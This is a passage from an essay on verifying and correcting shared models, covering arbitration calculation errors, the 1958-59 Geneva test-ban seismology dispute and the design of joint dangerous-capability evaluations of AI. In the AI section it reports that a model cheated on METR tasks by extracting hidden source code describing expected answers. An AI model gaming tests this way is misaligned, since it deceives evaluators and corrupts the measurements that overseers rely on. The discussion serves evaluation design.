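The 2019 line in the same table is also inconsistent. It lists the project's net revenue as $372,258,654 and the company's share as $176,481,586, but 50.1 percent of that revenue is $186,501,586. If the revenue is right, the company received about $8.5 million too little even after the correction. The mistake could also be in the revenue, in which case the compensation is right. It is worth rerunning the model after a correction too, since the people making it are working with the same complicated tables and often in a hurry.

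### Why these errors surface late

Chevron and Ecuador filed the last versions of their models in mid-October 2025, a month before the award. They could test the models as much as they liked, but they learned only from the award which costs the tribunal would exclude. In the ConocoPhillips case, the tribunal was still changing its tax figures while it wrote. Modellers in a joint study can run into the same problem if new data arrive after they have finished their checks and they update the model just before the report is due.

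After the result comes out, the losing party has the most reason to look for mistakes. Ecuador and Venezuela both had to pay, and both applied within the time limits of 30 and 45 days. Chevron would have gained from correcting the missing 30 days on its invoices, but it asked the tribunal to leave the award unchanged. It may not have noticed the mistake, or it may have thought that a full check would cost it more than it gained. Errors that favour the losing party may therefore stay hidden more often, because the winner has to risk a good result to report them.

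People also find it much harder to notice mistakes than to avoid making them. Aurigemma and Panko (2010), in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, report that people fill in spreadsheet cells correctly about 95 to 98 percent of the time, but succeed only about 50 to 80 percent of the time when checking whether a cell contains an error. They also tested two automatic checking tools on spreadsheets with naturally made human errors and found the tools almost useless.

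Small error rates add up in a large model. *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) reports audits of three large spreadsheets in which between 1.1 and 2.5 percent of the cells contained an original error. At a rate of 1 percent, a spreadsheet with 300 cells would contain three errors on average. If errors occur independently, the chance that it has none is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 percent.

*Thinking is Bad* (2008) describes experiments in which individual inspectors found 50 to 60 percent of the errors that researchers had planted in spreadsheets. An inspector who finds 55 percent would miss 1.35 of those three errors on average. A second inspector with the same success rate would reduce this to about 0.6 if the two missed errors independently, but they would probably tend to miss the same ones, because some errors are harder to see. Proofreaders notice about 85 to 95 percent of misspellings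 that don't form a word, but only about 70 percent of those that do, such as "love" for "live". Similarly, a tax of $54,300 looks ordinary unless the reader compares it with the other years.

### What each check can find

Reading through a model is therefore a poor substitute for running it. Each kind of run finds different faults.

| Fault | Rerun with the inputs entered afresh | Sensitivity run | Independent rebuild |
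|---|---|---|---|
| The modeller enters an agreed input wrongly | Yes | Rarely | Yes, if the second modeller also enters the inputs afresh |
| The modeller forgets to turn on a switch | Yes | Yes, if somebody tests that switch | Yes, if the second modeller also sets the switches afresh |
| The specification allows two readings | Only if the rerunner chooses the other reading | No | Only if the second modeller chooses the other reading |
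| The formula is wrong | No | Sometimes, with extreme values | Usually, if the second modeller works from the problem |
| The specification omits a cost | No | No | Often, if the second modeller works from the problem |
| The result depends heavily on an uncertain input | No | Yes | No |
| Every party accepts a false record | No | No | No |

Sensitivity runs are good at finding switches that have no effect. If somebody had asked how much the award would rise without the exclusion for public relations, the tribunal would have set the exclusion to zero and seen no change in the total, because it was already zero. But the parties usually choose sensitivity runs for inputs they are unsure about, and nobody was unsure about the exclusion.

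Rebuilding a model independently is the most expensive way to check it, and it finds the most errors. A modeller who rebuilt the ConocoPhillips calculation from the Venezuelan tax laws would have seen that the tax was in dollars per barrel, but one who was given the tribunal's table of yearly taxes would have copied the mistake.

None of these checks can reveal a mistake in something everybody accepts. If the neighbouring orchard's owner exaggerated the harvest, the company and the village will both use the wrong yield, and a sensitivity run can show only how much a lower yield would matter. The checks also can't settle questions of judgment. Ecuador's rerun showed that the tribunal had not followed its own decisions, but no rerun could show whether half the fees of Chevron's lawyers in Ecuador was the right share to exclude.

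### A rerun before release

A tribunal or joint study team could have the model rerun before it issues the result. Once its decisions were final, it would send each side's modeller the text of those that affect the calculation, but not its own total. Each modeller would enter the decisions afresh and return a completed file within, say, two weeks. The tribunal or study team would then compare the files line by line with its own, correct any errors and spell out any unstated choices before releasing the result.

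This would probably have caught the missing exclusions in *Chevron v Ecuador*, because Ecuador found the discrepancy from the text of the award alone. The correction in that case came 80 days after the award, and the one in the ConocoPhillips case took nearly six months. Two weeks is short by comparison, but most results may have no serious mistake, and their recipients would gain nothing from the wait. The extra time is easiest to justify when the model is complicated and a lot of money depends on the result.

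Confidentiality is the more serious problem, since anyone who reruns the model learns the result early. An employee of a listed company could trade its shares before the market knows, and a losing party could move its money or leave a voluntary study. The parties might also use the preview to reargue decisions they dislike. The tribunal can require the modellers to keep the result from their clients, and can limit comments to whether the calculation matches its stated decisions. Jones's proposed agreement for instructing the experts after the hearing would be a good place to set both requirements.

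If the parties don't trust each other's modellers to keep a secret, a neutral modeller could do the rerun. But they would need time to learn the model, and would have less reason than the loser's expert to keep looking for mistakes. A practice run with invented decisions could expose unclear instructions early without revealing anything about the result. But it would not have caught the mistakes in *Chevron v Ecuador*, because the tribunal made them when it entered its real decisions.

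In a joint study the parties receive the results together, so an early rerun by both sides gives neither an advantage, but it may tempt the losing side to reopen assumptions that the log shows as agreed. For the orchard, the whole exercise would take the two advisers an afternoon. If the parties can't afford that, someone who did not enter the inputs should at least retype them from the final report and check whether the total is the same.

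## Correcting an error after the result is known

Suppose the orchard study reports a net value of 1,920, above the 1,500 the village requires to lease its land. A week later, the village's adviser finds that the modeller added the 400 for transport instead of subtracting it. The correct figure is (5,000 − 3,000 − 400) × 0.8 = 1,280, which is below the village's threshold.

The company accepts the arithmetic but says it would have argued for a price of 55 instead of 50 if it had known the price would matter. At 55 the orchard passes again, with 1,680. The company may be sincere, but it knows that it needs a price of at least 52.75. The modeller has already told the village that the orchard is a good investment, and may find it easier to support the new price than to withdraw the advice.

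### Doglemor v Caledor

An arbitration tribunal in London faced this problem in 2020, with $54 million at stake. Mikhail Khabarov, a manager at Alexander Bogatikov's Russian haulage group, had an option to buy 30 percent of the group for $60 million. Bogatikov pushed him out in 2017, before he could use the option, and Bogatikov's side later admitted breaking the agreement. The tribunal only had to decide what the shares had been worth in March 2018. Khabarov's side valued the whole group at about $599 million, while Bogatikov's side said the group's tax liabilities made it practically worthless.

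After the hearing, the tribunal told the two sides to produce an agreed valuation model into which it could enter its own decisions. With those decisions entered, the model gave an *enterprise value* (the value of the business before subtracting its debts) of $305 million. The tribunal then had to subtract the debts, including $90 million for back taxes, to find the *equity value*, the value of the owners' shares. But it typed the 90 as a positive number, so the model added the back taxes instead of subtracting them.

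| Millions of dollars | As the tribunal entered it | With the tax subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise value | 305 | 305 |
| Back taxes | +90 | −90 |
| Other deductions | −3 | −3 |
| Equity value | 392 | 212 |
| 30 percent of the equity | 118 | 64 |
| Price of the option | −60 | −60 |
| Damages | 58 | 4 |

Giving a figure the wrong sign changes the total by twice that figure, so the equity value was too high by 180 and the damages by 54. Sir Ross Cranston, the High Court judge who later heard the case, called the error "the sort of simple mistake any of us can make" (*Doglemor Trade Ltd & Ors v Caledor Consulting Ltd & Anor*, 2020).

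The tribunal had checked its result against a version of the model from November 2019. It wrote in the award that this version gave exactly the same $118 million for the shares, and took the match as confirmation that it had used the final version correctly. But the tribunal had overlooked an instruction in the final version to enter the tax as a negative number. The November version had no such instruction. Since both versions gave $118 million, the November version presumably also added whatever number the tribunal typed, so both totals contained the same error.

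Setting the tax to zero would have revealed the mistake. With no back taxes, the equity value would have been 302 and the damages about $31 million, yet the tribunal had awarded Khabarov nearly twice that. In *It pays to check*, Cole argues that an independent review before the tribunal issued the award would probably have prevented the error. The New Zealand arbitration centre that published her article sells such reviews, but a reviewer would have needed only a few minutes to find this error.

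### Why the tribunal refused to correct it

The tribunal issued its award on 21 January 2020, and Bogatikov's side asked for a correction two days later. Under the rules of the London Court of International Arbitration (LCIA), a tribunal may correct "any error in computation" within 28 days of such a request. The tribunal apologised and admitted the mistake, but on 14 February it refused to change the award.

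The tribunal explained that it had gone back and forth between the model's inputs and the result, checking whether the total looked reasonable, rather than working through the model once. If it had seen a result of $4 million, it would have looked again at the group's *EBITDA margin* (profit before interest, tax and depreciation as a share of revenue), for which the experts had proposed 7.1 and 13.5 percent. The evidence was poor, and the tribunal believed that Bogatikov's side had withheld later accounts because they would have hurt its case. The tribunal said that awarding $4 million would be "radically different" from what it had intended, and that $58 million was still a reasonable sum between the two sides' positions.

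The tribunal doubted its profit margin and had good reason to reconsider it before settling on damages of $4 million. Khabarov had to pay $60 million for 30 percent of the group's equity, so the option was worth something only if the equity was worth more than $200 million. At $212 million, the option was barely worth using, and a small change in the enterprise value would have had a large effect on the damages. With an enterprise value 10 percent higher, the damages would have been about $13 million, more than three times as much.

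But the tribunal could not justify $58 million this way without much larger changes. With the tax subtracted, that total would require an enterprise value of about $485 million, 59 percent more than the tribunal had found, so its own findings no longer yielded the total it was defending. It did not claim that the evidence supported such an enterprise value, and it declined to speculate about where a review of the margin would lead.

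### A tool for judgment or a commitment to the output

In the High Court, Graham Dunning, for Bogatikov's side, argued that the tribunal had decided each input on its own evidence and used the model to turn those decisions into a value. The tribunal had written in its award that the decisions would "dictate" the result. It did not call its process "iterative" until it refused the correction.

Christopher Harris, for Khabarov's side, pointed out that the award also described the model as "a tool to assist us", and said that a reasonable overall result mattered more than complete confidence in each part. He argued that if the court allowed only the arithmetic to change, the tribunal would have to make an award it considered unjust. He wanted the court to let the tribunal reconsider the whole valuation, or at least the profit margin, the discount rate and the back taxes.

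The tribunal looked at the total as well as the parts, as experienced people should, especially if many of the inputs are rough guesses, but it still missed an error of $54 million. Khabarov's side valued the shares at $180 million, which implied damages of $120 million after subtracting the option price, and Bogatikov's side said the shares were worth nothing. With a range that wide, a tribunal could find almost any figure near the middle reasonable. If it is also allowed to change the inputs whenever the corrected total surprises it, the parties can't rely on the reasons it gave for those inputs.

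On 4 December 2020, Cranston sent the award back to the tribunal. He called the mistake "an error of implementation", because the tribunal had not done what it said it was doing, and held that the mistake had caused substantial injustice. The tribunal had to correct the sign but keep its figures for the back taxes and the discount rate, since it had given complete reasons for both.

He let the tribunal reconsider the profit margin. The award showed that the tribunal had suspected the margin was too low but had not pursued the question, because the mistaken total looked adequate. A clause in the option agreement also limited damages to $60 million, so a higher margin could have added only another $2 million. Once the total fell to $4 million, neither reason for leaving the margin alone still applied. The tribunal had to reach a final view on the margin from the existing evidence and recalculate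 the damages with its other findings unchanged.

Quadrant Chambers, a group of barristers, wrote in a commentary that the tribunal had made its mistake worse by refusing to correct it. However, the court could intervene on this ground only because the tribunal had admitted the mistake. Cranston thought this requirement protected arbitration from too much judicial interference. It also means that arbitrators who deny an obvious mistake are safer from this kind of challenge than those who admit it.

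### The 1958 Conference of Experts

A joint study can also run into trouble after its result is out, even if nobody has miscalculated. In July 1958, scientists from four Western and four communist countries met in Geneva to work out how to detect violations of a ban on nuclear tests. President Eisenhower had insisted that they do this before any political talks. He called such studies "necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". The two sides understood this phrase differently, according to Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*. The Soviet government thought a treaty would follow, while the Americans thought the scientists would find out whether one was feasible.

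By late August the scientists had agreed on a report recommending a worldwide network of 170 to 180 control posts, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Geneva Report*. Underground explosions were the hardest to police, because their seismic waves resemble those of earthquakes. The scientists planned to distinguish them by whether the ground first moves up or down. An explosion pushes outwards on all sides, so distant instruments should all register an upward movement first. An earthquake also pulls in some directions, so some instruments should register a downward movement first.

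The scientists had data from only one underground nuclear explosion, an American test called Rainier, with a yield of 1.7 kilotons (equivalent to 1,700 tons of TNT). They estimated that the network would identify 90 percent of earthquakes as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion. The other 10 percent, between 20 and 100 a year, might need an inspection on the ground. They made this estimate "on the basis of existing data", according to the report quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* They made no recommendation about high-altitude explosions, for which they had no test data (Jacobson and Stein, 1966, *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*).

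In October 1958, the United States carried out more underground tests in Nevada. The seismic signals were only about 60 percent as strong as the Rainier data had suggested, and the first movement was harder to see. American officials concluded that what the scientists had said about 5-kiloton explosions applied instead to explosions of about 20 kilotons. On 30 December they discussed what to do, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*. James Fisk, who had led the American scientists in Geneva, said that their presentation of the Rainier data had not ruled out reopening the question. Ambassador James Wadsworth expected the Soviet side to be suspicious at first but probably to accept the data.

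On 5 January 1959, Wadsworth presented the findings to his Soviet counterpart, Semyen Tsarapkin. Jacobson and Stein quote the American paper's estimate that there were "about double" as many earthquakes equivalent to a given explosion as the experts had thought. Richards and Zavales put the increase at ten to fifteen times, perhaps because they were counting the earthquakes that the network could not identify. That number depends on both how many earthquakes there are and what share the network can identify. If the network identifies 90 percent of 1,000 earthquakes, 100 remain unidentified, but if there are 2,000 earthquakes and it identifies only 50 percent, 1,000 remain. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, soon told Congress that the world might have 700 to 3,000 unidentified events a year equivalent to 5 kilotons.

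### How the Soviet side replied

Tsarapkin refused to let a technical group study the data. He said that someone could always discover new information, and that political negotiations needed a fixed basis, which was the 1958 report. He argued that the organisation that would run the network could deal with the new data once that organisation existed. He also accused the Americans of using the data to justify sending ten times as many inspection teams.

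His argument was similar to the case for freezing a version of a model. If either side can reopen a study whenever it has new data, the study may never support a treaty. He also had reason to be suspicious, because the Americans had set off the explosions and analysed the signals themselves, and American opponents of a test ban welcomed the results. But keeping the old estimate could have hurt the Soviet Union. The American draft treaty called for an inspection of every unidentified event above 5 kilotons. If the new data were right, the Soviet government would have agreed to far more inspections than it expected.

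The Americans also had no solution to offer when Wadsworth presented the data on 5 January. Their panel on improving the network first met the next day. According to the State Department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement*, replacing the 10 seismometers planned for each post with 100 would make signals 1.5 to 2.5 times clearer against the background noise, and small unmanned stations between the posts would help even more. The panel also warned that the new estimates still came from a small sample.

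A joint proposal for improving the network might have been better received, but the Americans doubted they could wait. Journalists already knew about the data, Eisenhower wanted to tell the truth about it, and some officials thought the government would never agree on reasonable proposals to go with it. Wadsworth later wrote that the data "spread a pall over the negotiations from which they never completely recovered".

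The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, tried to separate the technical issue from the political one. When a member of parliament asked whether the data reopened the agreement, he replied that the scientists would have to consider the data, which need not affect the political terms (Hansard's *HC Deb 22 January 1959 vol 598 cc407-8* (1959)). But the data affected how many foreign inspectors might enter the Soviet Union, which was also a political question.

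### What the later technical group achieved

The Soviet government eventually agreed to another technical meeting, held in November and December 1959. Barth writes in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* that the head of the Soviet delegation, Yevgeny Fedorov, treated the 1958 report as legally binding. The Americans had recorded the Nevada explosions with a different kind of seismograph from the one the report specified, so the Soviet scientists dismissed the data as irrelevant. Fisk replied that no existing instrument met the specification.

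The two sides also disagreed about which records to count. Soviet scientists excluded stations between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres from the explosions, where signals are weaker, and this raised the average strength. The Americans insisted on using every record. The two delegations then fitted different formulas for the seismic magnitude M of an explosion of Y kilotons:

American formula: M = 3.65 + log Y

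Soviet formula: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

For an explosion of 1 kiloton, log Y is zero, so the formulas give magnitudes of 3.65 and 4.2. Even this small difference can greatly change the estimated number of earthquakes at least as strong as the explosion, because weak earthquakes are much more common than strong ones. The Americans estimated 25,000 such earthquakes a year, while the Soviet delegation's final figure was 3,000. At 20 kilotons the formulas give 4.95 and 5.07, so the dispute was mostly about small explosions. A formula that seismologists published in 1981 for a common type of rock at the Nevada site gives 3.92 for 1 kiloton. If the magnitude scales are comparable, this is almost exactly halfway between the two earlier values for 1 kiloton.

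The Americans also raised a possibility that the 1958 report had not covered. A country could set off a bomb in a large underground cavity, which in theory might weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300. Hans Bethe, who supported a test ban, and Albert Latter, who opposed one, argued that the theory was correct. The Soviet scientists rejected it in the formal sessions. The American delegate Harold Brown claimed in *Telegram From Harold Brown to McCone* that they accepted it in private, but he was not a neutral witness, since he also used the telegram to urge his government to resume testing.

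The group could not agree on a joint conclusion, so its report had one agreed annex on improving the network and three separate annexes with the Soviet, British and American views. The delegates agreed more easily on future instruments than on the existing data, perhaps because nobody yet knew what the new instruments would show.

In February 1960, the Americans proposed banning underground tests only above a seismic magnitude of 4.75. The Soviet side accepted the threshold in March, on the condition that nobody carried out smaller tests for the time being. The two sides could therefore agree on a limit that instruments could measure, although they still disagreed about how to convert magnitude into kilotons. They never turned this agreement into a treaty, and the test ban of 1963 did not cover underground explosions.

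The American correction later needed correcting too. According to Richards and Zavales, Romney had estimated that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from a 5-kiloton explosion. By the early 1970s, the number was approximately zero, partly because seismology had improved and partly because Romney had overestimated how many earthquakes there were. He put the worldwide number of earthquakes of magnitude 4 or above at about 20,000 a year, and the modern figure is about 7,500.

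### Clauses to write in advance

The arbitrators had failed to carry out their own decision, while the scientists in Geneva had made a reasonable estimate from very little data. A joint study needs different rules for the two situations. A problem can be treated as a calculation error if someone could have found it on the day the result came out, using only the assumptions log, the specification, the frozen version and the recorded decisions. The modellers should correct such errors. If the problem came to light only through later information, it is new evidence, and the parties have to decide whether to use it.

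For the orchard, the parties could agree on these rules before they see a result.

| What someone finds | Example | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| A calculation error | The modeller added transport instead of subtracting it | The modellers correct the result and reissue it |
| An unfinished decision | The log says "price may be too low, but the orchard passes anyway" | The parties reconsider that input and no other |
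| An ambiguous instruction | The log doesn't say which average of monthly prices to use | The modellers report both results |
| New evidence | The region's largest buyer closes after the report comes out | The old result stays on record, and the modellers publish a second run beside it |

The correction window should open when the parties receive the completed model, since they can't check a total without it. Thirty days, the limit Ecuador had, is reasonable, and Bogatikov's side needed only two days. If someone finds a serious error after that, the modellers should publish the corrected figure, but a lease that the village has already signed would stand unless both sides agreed to change it.

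The parties also need to decide how large an error must be before the modellers reissue the result. They should measure its effect on the final figure, but a percentage threshold alone is risky. A threshold of 3 percent would have left ConocoPhillips with $227 million too much. In the orchard study, even a tiny error matters if correcting it moves the result from 1,498 to 1,502 and so changes whether the orchard passes. The clause could require a new report if the errors together move the net value by more than 1 percent or change whether the orchard passes. The modellers should list smaller errors too, since several may add up.

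The assumptions log should also include the reasons for each value and any question the parties have left open, so that settled inputs are not reopened. In the example at the start, the parties had agreed on a price of 50 from the market records, so the company could not raise it to 55 after learning that it needed a price of 52.75.

Decision-makers who want to check the total against their judgment can write down in advance which results would prompt a review and which inputs they would review. The tribunal in *Doglemor* could have recorded that it would review the profit margin if the damages came out below $20 million or above $50 million. It would then have reviewed the margin when it saw $58 million, and might have found the sign error. Arbitrators may dislike this because it could look as if they had chosen the answer first. But they probably have some expectation anyway, and writing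 it down makes it harder to adjust later.

Someone who did not make the calculation, such as a neutral modeller named by the parties at the start, should decide whether it contains an error, so that a correction doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to admit a mistake. If an unfinished decision has to be reopened, the original decision-makers are usually the best people to complete it, because they heard the evidence. They should do so before the modeller tells them the new total, although with a simple model they could easily work it out.

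The parties can set a date for reviewing new evidence and agree on how to collect and analyse it. The scientists in Geneva could have called their estimate provisional and planned to revise it after five more underground explosions. They could also have specified which seismographs to use, which stations to exclude and how to fit a formula, and given both sides access to the raw records. This would have settled several of the arguments of 1959 before anyone knew which side the answers would favour.

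A revised estimate might not have saved a comprehensive ban, because it could still have led to more inspections than the Soviet government would tolerate unless the treaty also capped their number. In 1961, the Americans wanted twenty inspections a year in the Soviet Union, and the Soviets offered three. With better seismic data, the two sides could have known how many suspicious events to expect, but they would still have had to negotiate how much risk of cheating one side would accept and how many foreign inspectors the other would admit.

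## Designing a joint study of dangerous AI capabilities

Before releasing an AI system, a developer may want to know whether it could help someone attack a computer network or make a biological weapon. Governments want to know too, and outside evaluators often run some of the tests. They can all look at the same test and still disagree about the danger, because the score depends on choices such as how many attempts the system gets and what counts as success. Once they know the score, each can see which choices would have supported its position.

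### What the parties have to settle

Suppose a developer, a government institute and an outside evaluator want to know whether a new model would help novices with hazardous laboratory work. Their agreement could contain these entries.

| What to settle | Example of an entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version the developer plans to release, which it keeps unchanged for two years |
| Safeguards | One round with every safeguard on and one with the filters off |
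| Elicitation | Four hours of training for each participant, and the tools the developer recommends |
| Tasks | Harmless tasks that need some of the same skills as the hazardous work |
| Comparison group | Novices who have the internet but no AI |
| Primary outcome | The share of people who finish all the core tasks |
| Scoring rule | Scorers don't know who had AI; anyone who drops out counts as a failure |
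| Containment | Safe materials and supervised rooms |
| Stop conditions | A safety officer halts the study after an injury or a leak |
| Threshold for action | The developer adds safeguards before release if AI at least doubles the success rate |
| Publication | The evaluator publishes within 60 days, whatever the result; reviewers may remove only hazardous details and trade secrets |

*Elicitation* is testers' effort to get a system's best performance, for example through prompts, tools, repeated attempts and a larger computing budget. The *primary outcome* is the one result the parties will use to answer their question. If they don't name it in advance, someone can measure many outcomes and report only the most convenient one.

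Safeguards get their own entry because a model that is harmless with them can be dangerous without them. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and many also use separate filters, called classifiers, to block dangerous questions and answers. Testing with the filters on shows what an ordinary user could get, while testing with them off comes closer to what someone could get by stealing the model or bypassing the filters. The parties may need both results, since a big difference means that safety depends heavily on the filters.

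### One model with scores of 62.7 and 99.9 percent

ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions, clearly shows the effect of elicitation. It doesn't test dangerous capabilities, but the same problem would arise in a test that did. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two *harnesses*, the software that connects a model to a test. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores for six levels of reasoning effort, including these four.

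| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores with each harness, 62.7 and 99.9 percent, come from different effort levels. Changing the harness adds 35.9 points at maximum effort and 45.1 at high effort. If the parties had agreed to act at 80 percent without naming a harness, they would now disagree about whether Astra had reached the threshold. Spending more wouldn't have settled the disagreement, because the run that scored 62.7 percent cost more (about $26,000) than the run that scored 99.9 percent (about $19,000).

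According to ARC Prize, the Standard harness compares models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, while the Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with features its own developer designed. A study of dangerous capabilities usually needs a test like the Provider Adapter, because a malicious user would choose the best tools available. ARC Prize now plans to report and label both scores.

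Labels matter because scores get quoted without their set-ups. OpenAI cited the 99.9 percent in its announcement of Astra. People then compared it with the 7.8 percent that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored with the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the news site had made the same comparison without a warning.

OpenAI had already objected to the official set-up in July, after seeing Sol's low scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says the company was "puzzled" by them. Its objection may well have been right, but a developer has a strong reason to look for settings that raise its score on a puzzle test. It may not look as hard on a test of dangerous capabilities, where a low score is more convenient. The agreement should therefore require the developer to hand over its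 best settings, and should let an evaluator who would be glad to find a higher score try to improve on them.

### What to do about cheating

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, had trouble with the scoring rule when it tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol often cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the time horizon in three ways.

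| How METR treated cheating | Time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves two honestly, fails two and cheats on six. Its success rate is 20 percent if cheating counts as failure, 80 percent if it counts as success, and 50 percent if the testers discard the six cheating attempts. For Sol, discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

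METR's existing rule counted cheating as failure. The rule makes sense for someone who wants working software, since a program that only tricks the test is useless. But cheating can involve finding a hidden weakness in a computer system, which attackers also do. In a cybersecurity study, the parties could score the task as a failure and report the cheating separately as evidence of a dangerous skill.

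Even with a rule set in advance, METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied. A joint agreement could set a limit on invalid attempts, say 10 percent, above which the parties treat the result as inconclusive and repair the test. The parties should also agree on the instructions given to the model, because METR believes the wording can affect how often the model cheats.

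### A randomised trial with novices

Tests of a model alone can't show how much it would help a person. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 76 could use the internet, and the other 77 could also use leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The participants worked on harmless versions of tasks that model the creation of a virus. The primary outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks.

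The trial was not fully a joint study. The nonprofit Active Site ran it, and the paper names no commissioning body. The Frontier Model Forum (an industry body of AI developers), Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation funded it. The first two each had a representative on the advisory board, which advised on the design and authorised publication. Employees of several AI companies also helped with the design and operations. Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the design, but a sceptic might still ask for a board without funder representatives to authorise publication.

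Before the participants started, the researchers registered the trial, including the primary outcome and when a public random-number service would generate the numbers for assigning people to groups. They registered the detailed statistical plan after the study had begun but before they knew who had been in which group. Between the two registrations, they changed some rules. On the second day, they eased the standard for moving on from the warm-up task because few people were passing. They replaced the planned statistical test with one better suited to small numbers of successes. After the trial, they lowered the pass mark for one core task to a fifth of the original, to match what their own staff could achieve.

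Changes like these would be suspicious if the researchers had known which group was ahead. They may have known that few people were succeeding, but not whether a lower pass mark would favour AI. Parties to a joint study who discover that a rule is unworkable can also change it before they see who is in which group, with a neutral person keeping the list until then.

### What 5.2 against 6.6 percent can tell us

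Four people in the AI group completed the core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead, with 7.8 percent. The researchers had assumed success rates of 40.4 percent with AI and 18.8 percent without, or about 31 and 14 successes. On those assumptions, about 75 people per group would have given them a 90 percent chance of detecting the difference. At the internet group's actual rate, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

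The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI making success much less likely or more than twice as likely. If the parties had agreed to add safeguards whenever AI at least doubles the success rate, they could not have determined from this trial whether to add them.

Hong and colleagues then combined the results from all five tasks, including the warm-up and a final measurement task. They estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They designed this *post hoc* analysis after seeing the results. They chose its statistical model by how well it predicted held-back data, and the alternatives gave broadly similar combined estimates. Combining the tasks let them use more of the evidence, but they were answering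 a different question from the one they had registered, and the interval still includes a doubling of the success rate.

The result also depended on whom the study counted. For one core task, 68.8 percent of the AI group and 55.3 percent of the internet group succeeded, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. Among people who had attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the figures were 79.7 and 62.5 percent, and the difference was significant. The main analysis counted everybody, which was the more cautious choice because AI might have affected who stayed.

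### Choosing the people and the models

The comparison group supplies the baseline, which experts can badly misjudge. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the trial's results. The median virologist expected 30 percent of the internet group to complete the core tasks, more than four times the actual figure. Someone who had tested only the AI group and compared it with the virologists' guess would have concluded that AI makes novices much worse at the tasks.

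The organisers also have to keep the comparison group away from AI. Hong and colleagues blocked AI sites on participants' devices and the network, but four of the 76 people in the internet group reported occasionally using AI tools to study. Excluding these four people did not change the conclusions.

Novices may not get the best out of a model. In Hong and colleagues' study, 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although pictures may help with troubleshooting. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst case, since more skilled users or better tools could make a larger difference. The parties could recruit people with different levels of skill, as RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* did in a trial with 157 participants, half of whom had no access to AI.

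Long studies are hard to tie to one model version, because developers release new models before the study ends. Hong and colleagues gave their AI group two new models in the last weeks of the trial, so the result doesn't describe a single system. They published it in February 2026, but it described models from the previous summer. In a post for METR (2026), one of the trial's authors proposes running such trials about twice a year, with quick tests of each new model in between. The trial cost $1.9 million, which he thinks AI companies could pay through a shared fund.

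This schedule makes sense only if a developer can tighten the safeguards later. Once a developer has published a model's *weights*, the numbers that make it work, people can keep their copies and remove the safeguards. The parties would need the trial's result before the developer releases such a model.

### From a result to a decision

The parties need to decide how much risk a given success rate implies. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters how different trial results would change their estimates of the chance of a large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028. The median estimate rose from 0.3 to 0.7 percent when forecasters were asked to suppose that a repeat of the trial found 25 percent of participants succeeding with AI and 5 percent without it. The parties could first agree on how much extra risk they would accept and then use such estimates to choose a threshold. But these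 estimates are judgments, and the same forecasters had expected 27 percent of the AI group to succeed in the original trial, when only 5.2 percent did.

They also need a rule for inconclusive results. For the threshold of doubling, they could compare the whole confidence interval with 2:

- if the interval is entirely below 2, the developer may relax the extra safeguards
- if it is entirely above 2, the developer must add them before release
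- if it includes 2, the extra safeguards stay until a larger study is finished

The last rule would apply to the trial by Hong and colleagues. If the developer could release the model without extra safeguards after an inconclusive result, it would have a reason to prefer a small study, because small studies have wide intervals. Having to keep the safeguards gives it a reason to pay for a larger study. The developer can object that it may have to bear the cost of unnecessary safeguards, so the parties should also agree on a date for the larger study.

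Safeguards take time to build. The METR post advises companies to develop them before a trial reveals a problem, and to think beforehand about which results would make them necessary.

### Containment and stopping

A study of dangerous capabilities can itself cause harm. In their trial, Hong and colleagues used low-risk materials and chose tasks that would not be dangerous when combined. An ethics board and a biosafety committee approved the work. These precautions made the trial safer but less realistic, because the participants never combined the steps into one project. The parties should record this kind of compromise, since a person who can do each step separately may still fail to complete the whole project.

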